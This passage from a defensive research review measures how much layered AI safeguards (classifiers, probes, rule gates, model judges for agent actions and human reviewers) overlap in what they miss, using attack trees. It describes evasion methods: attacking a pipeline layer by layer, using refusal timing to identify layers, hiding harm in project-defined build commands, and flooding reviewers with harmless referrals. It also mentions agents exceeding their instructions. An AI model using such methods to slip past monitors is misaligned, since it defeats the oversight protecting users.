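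The overlap extended to refusals by the chat model, Gemma, which are also a control. In the hardest version of the test, the classifier Qwen3Guard caught 40 per cent of all harmful requests. It caught 55 per cent of those that Gemma refused, but only 26 per cent of those that Gemma answered. A company that put the overall miss rate of 60 per cent into its attack tree would be too optimistic, because the classifier missed 74 per cent of the requests that Gemma failed to refuse.

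Adding monitors did little to fix this. Karne allowed false alarms on at most 1 per cent of harmless requests. Under that limit, the best single monitor missed 153 of 344 harmful requests on which Gemma's refusals were unreliable, and all seven together missed 184. This is probably because monitors that share one limit must each use a stricter threshold, and the weak monitors take up part of the limit that the best one could have used to catch more harmful requests. When each monitor in the best pair had its own 1 per cent limit, the pair missed 108, but its false-alarm rate rose to 1.8 per cent. At that rate, the best single monitor missed only 116.

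Retraining helped much more. After Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on varied wordings of both harmful and harmless requests, it caught 89 per cent of the requests Gemma answers, up from 24 per cent. It also wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of harmless requests that contain an alarming word, up from 0.4 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on the chat model's internal activity with separate classifiers, using about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break Anthropic's safeguards. The probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. They tuned the combination on the same data they used to evaluate it, which inflates the result, but weighting the two scores equally worked almost as well.

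The probes around Vicuna added nothing because they blocked almost nothing under attack, whereas Anthropic's probe was nearly as good as the classifier it joined. Combining safeguards that use different methods seems worthwhile only when both are strong by themselves. None of these studies establishes how a hand-written rule would combine with a classifier. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* points out that the seven safeguards around Vicuna did not include such a rule.

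### Hiding which layer refused

The EchoLeak researchers bypassed Microsoft's controls one after another, and the same approach works on safeguards around a chat model. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that attacking a pipeline layer by layer succeeded 71 per cent of the time, while conventional attacks on the whole pipeline never succeeded.

An attacker working this way benefits from knowing which layer refused each attempt. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises companies to give all refusals the same format and response time. Timing can reveal the layer because a filter that checks the request can refuse at once, while one that checks the answer has to wait for the model to write it. The company can still record the responsible layer in its own logs for its engineers.

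This makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. The 71 per cent figure applies when the attacker can see which layer refused, but the method still succeeded 33 per cent of the time with no access to the target pipeline. McKenzie and colleagues also recommend keeping the filter models separate from any the public can obtain, so that an attacker can't practise on a copy.

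## Rules and model judges that check an agent's actions

A single command from an AI agent can delete a database or publish a password, so companies often put a gate between the agent and its tools to check each proposed action before it runs. The gate can use fixed rules, a language model as a judge, or both. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, an October 2026 preprint, Chenglin Yang tested whether rules and judges miss the same actions.

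The study uses one layer of 174 rules and four model judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each rule is a text pattern, and the layer reacts when an action matches one. The rules come from a program that Yang presented in *AgentTrust* (2026), so the study partly tests its author's own software.

Every gate received the text of the proposed action (the tool, the command and its settings) and nothing about the user's request. Yang also hid a written description of each action from the judges, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that gave the answer away. The rules checked the descriptions too, but hiding them from the rules changed only two verdicts on the dangerous actions.

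Of the 1,119 actions, a correct gate should block 560, allow 379 and give a warning for 180. Misses are counted on the 560.

A gate can return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", where "review" refers the action to a person. Yang counts misses in two ways. The lenient count includes only "allow" and "warn", and the strict count also includes "review".

### Seven joint misses or twenty-nine

On the lenient count, two pairs of gates compare as follows:

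| Pair | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (8 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (6 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Haiku is more accurate than the rules, but it adds less protection when used alongside Opus. Of the 59 dangerous actions that Opus missed, the rules caught 52 and Haiku caught 30, or about half, although Haiku catches almost 90 per cent of dangerous actions overall.

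Yang couldn't establish why the judges miss the same actions. Some actions may be hard for any language model. This shared difficulty explained 32 to 62 per cent of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted reviews. Pairs of judges missed disguised commands together less often than plain ones, so disguise doesn't seem to be the cause, although the numbers were small.

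### Counting equivalent layers

Yang turns a joint miss rate into a number of independent layers. If n layers fail independently and each misses a share g of attacks, all of them miss a share gⁿ. Setting this equal to the measured joint miss rate and solving for n gives

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

When the layers have different miss rates, g is the geometric mean of those rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). If two layers fail independently, their joint miss rate is p₁p₂, or g², so n is 2.

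For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119, and

n = ln(0.0125) ÷ ln(0.119) ≈ 2.1

For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105, and

n = ln(0.0518) ÷ ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3

Adding Haiku to Opus adds the equivalent of about a third of an independent layer. The 95 per cent intervals are 1.7 to 2.5 for the first pair and 1.2 to 1.5 for the second.

The measure has a lower bound that is easy to overlook. Two gates overlap completely when the weaker one misses everything that the better one misses. The joint miss rate then equals the better gate's own rate, and n is

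ln(smaller miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

The lower bound is 1 if the two rates are equal and rises as they move apart. For the rules and Opus it is only 1.06. Yang also tested a list of 50 patterns that misses 86 per cent of dangerous actions. Paired with a judge, the list scores well, at 1.91 to 1.97, mostly because the lower bound is already 1.83 to 1.88.

On the strict count, any two of the four judges count as 1.22 to 1.44 layers, while the rules plus one judge count as 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges count as only 1.65. A fifth judge, from DeepSeek, overlapped with the others about as much as the Claude models do with each other, so using judges from different companies didn't help much.

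Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar overlap on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Nine models from seven families voted, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes gives

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6 votes. This figure isn't comparable with Yang's because it describes votes, whereas a single gate can block an action by itself.

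### Better rules that caught nothing new

Companies usually report how many attacks a gate misses when tested alone. Yang shows that this figure can be a poor measure of what the gate adds. Adding a pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent on the strict count, a relative reduction of 20 per cent.

To measure what a gate adds, Yang took three judges, found the dangerous actions that all three missed, and counted how many of those the new gate caught. Averaged over the four ways to choose three judges from four, the rules caught 21.5 of the missed actions and the fourth judge caught 5.5. With the extra pack, the rules caught exactly the same missed actions, because the judges already stopped everything the pack newly blocked.

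The pack still helps if the judges are offline or an attacker has found a way past all of them. The rules are then the only check left, and the pack reduces their misses by 16 actions in 560. Its value therefore depends on which control the analyst assumes has failed. This is a single example, and Yang warns against concluding from it that new rules always duplicate what judges catch.

A bad score can also be misleading. The list of 50 patterns misses 86 per cent of dangerous actions when used alone, but it caught about two that three judges had missed.

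### Which defence gets the credit

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tried to determine which defence provided which protection by testing four versions of a simple imitation chatbot. The first had no defences, the second had a filter that refuses certain phrases, and the third had limits on answer length, choice of model and request rate. The fourth had the filter and the limits, plus a login for its list of tools and a scrubber that removes credentials. The table shows how many times an automated scanner with 17 attacks observed a vulnerability.

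| Threat | No defences | Refusal filter | Usage limits | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaked private data | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Open access to tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaked instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive use | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

In the individual rows, the filter removes two threats completely and none of the other three. This breakdown is much more useful for an attack tree than the totals, which suggest that the filter removes about a third of the problem.

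But the column for usage limits overstates their protection, because they cannot recognise a jailbreak. The scanner sent requests so quickly that it hit the limit of five per second, and the remaining attacks never got a proper answer. When Maiorano slowed down the requests in a separate test of 60 attacks, the usage limits blocked none. A company that later raised its rate limit for a large customer could expose a data leak that it thought it had fixed.

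The design also compares a chatbot that has one defence with a chatbot that has none, so it doesn't show what each defence adds to the others. The filter removes 15 findings by itself, but judging by these counts, it would remove no more if the usage limits were already in place. A tester could measure this directly by starting with all the defences and removing one at a time.

Maiorano also put a real model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full set of defences and saw no extra blocking. However, the test detected only error codes and one fixed refusal phrase, so it could have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently.

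### How far the comparison holds

Yang's study did not test attackers who adapted to the gates. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, so the seven joint misses in 560 do not measure how often such an attacker would get past the gates.

The rules also had an advantage on most of the test set, because Yang's project had used 300 of the actions to tune them. For another 630, the team added a rule whenever an action exposed a gap, and kept the action in the set. The rules missed about 6 per cent of the dangerous actions in each of these groups. On the remaining 189 actions, which cover areas such as cloud accounts and software supply chains, they missed 52.9 per cent of the dangerous ones (46 of 87). Rules that miss half of all attacks can't add much protection to another control, even if the two make independent errors.

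Combining the three sets probably makes the rules look slightly more independent of Opus than they are, because most of the rules' misses come from the last set, where Opus missed hardly any actions. In the combined data, the odds that Opus misses an action are 0.86 times as high when the rules have missed it as when they have caught it. After Yang adjusted for differences between the sets, the odds were 2.2 times as high. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from no association. For Haiku and Opus, the adjusted figure is almost 13, so Opus's misses are still much more strongly associated with Haiku's than with the rules'.

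Within any one set, though, most of the intervals for rule pairs and judge pairs overlap. No rule pair passed the formal test of independence that Yang had planned. The data are consistent with independence but don't establish it.

Individual miss rates varied widely when the study was repeated with other model versions. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. The results for pairs changed little. On the strict count, the rules and a judge together were equivalent to 1.88 to 2.18 layers, and two judges to 1.20 to 1.37. The result was weaker on a set of risky commands from another team, where every gate missed most of the commands and the rule pairs fell about midway between complete overlap and independence.

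Rules and judges can also share a blind spot that the study wasn't designed to find. All of Yang's gates read the text of an action, which may not reveal what the action does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a build command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because each project defines the command differently. When the researchers hid harm in this way, six existing approval systems let it happen in 35 to 94 per cent of tasks. Their own system reduced the figure to 8 per cent by first running the command in an isolated copy and showing a model judge what changed. In an attack tree, this kind of hidden harm is a common cause and belongs under both the rules and the judge.

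### Actions that never reach the second gate

Yang's 1.3 per cent figure applies only if every action goes to both gates and either one can block it. *AgentTrust* instead describes a program that consults a judge only when its rules classify an action as ambiguous. If the rules allow a dangerous action outright, the judge never receives it and so can't block it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another such system, used in the company's programming agent. Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those inside the project, and a classifier checks riskier actions, such as most commands. An allow rule that is too broad would let actions bypass the classifier, so Anthropic suspends rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code.

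The classifier has two stages, and the system blocks an action only if both object. On 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, the first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent and the two stages together missed 17 per cent. The second stage is there to reduce false alarms, which fell from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. But it also makes the classifier easier to bypass. The two stages form an OR in the attack tree, because an attack that gets past either one gets past the classifier.

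### Where human review belongs

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person, far more than any other gate. The lenient count treats these referrals as catches, and on that count GPT-5.5 was the best judge, missing 8 actions (1.4 per cent). Counting referrals as misses, as the strict count does, raises the total to 55 (9.8 per cent) and makes it an ordinary judge. The choice of count reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and in all five the lenient count favoured GPT-5.5. For example, as a fourth judge it seemed to catch 21 actions that the Claude models had missed, but 8 of those were referrals.

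Which count is right depends on the person who receives the referral, and Yang had no data on that. The tree can represent both possibilities:

- Get a dangerous action past the gates (AND)
  - Get past the rules
  - Get past the judge and the reviewer (OR)
    - The judge allows the action
    - The judge refers the action, and the reviewer approves it

The minimal cut sets are {rules, judge} and {rules, reviewer}, so an attack has to get past only two controls, even though a company might describe this as three layers. The reviewer never sees an action that the judge wrongly allows, so human review can't stop an attack that has bypassed the judge. It could do so only if the company also sent the reviewer actions that the judge had allowed.

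If the reviewer stops a share h of the referred actions, GPT-5.5 and the reviewer together miss

(8 + 47 × (1 − h)) ÷ 560

The miss rate is 2.3 per cent if a reviewer stops 90 per cent of them and 5.6 per cent if the reviewer stops half.

Reviewers did much worse in an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company had 1,053 paid testers approve or reject an agent's commands, and replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. If its reviewer rejected dangerous commands at that rate, GPT-5.5 and the reviewer together would miss 8.7 per cent, close to the strict count.

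Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so 110 got past both. The classifier and the testers are worth 1.92 layers by Yang's measure, but this is weak evidence that they are nearly independent, because the lower bound for this pair is 1.88.

Anthropic was making a case for its classifier, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A referral might also get more attention than a routine prompt. Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of permission prompts, but 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Still, people who review code carefully may not be as careful when approving actions. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent also said they often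 approved some kinds of action without a close look.

The share h also depends on how many actions the gates refer. The testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. Referring every action let 57 per cent of the dangerous actions through, while referring 64 per cent of actions let through 42 per cent of the dangerous ones. The decline in reliability is an assumption, so the simulation can't show which referral rate is best for real people.

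It does show how an attacker could use the referrals. If a gate refers 88 per cent of harmless actions, an attacker who sends 50 of them before a dangerous one gives the reviewer 44 extra requests. That is 19 more than the simulated reviewer can handle, and the dangerous action then has about a 40 per cent chance of approval. An analyst can draw this attack as a cause beneath the reviewer's bypass node. The attack is harder to carry out when the gate refers fewer harmless actions.
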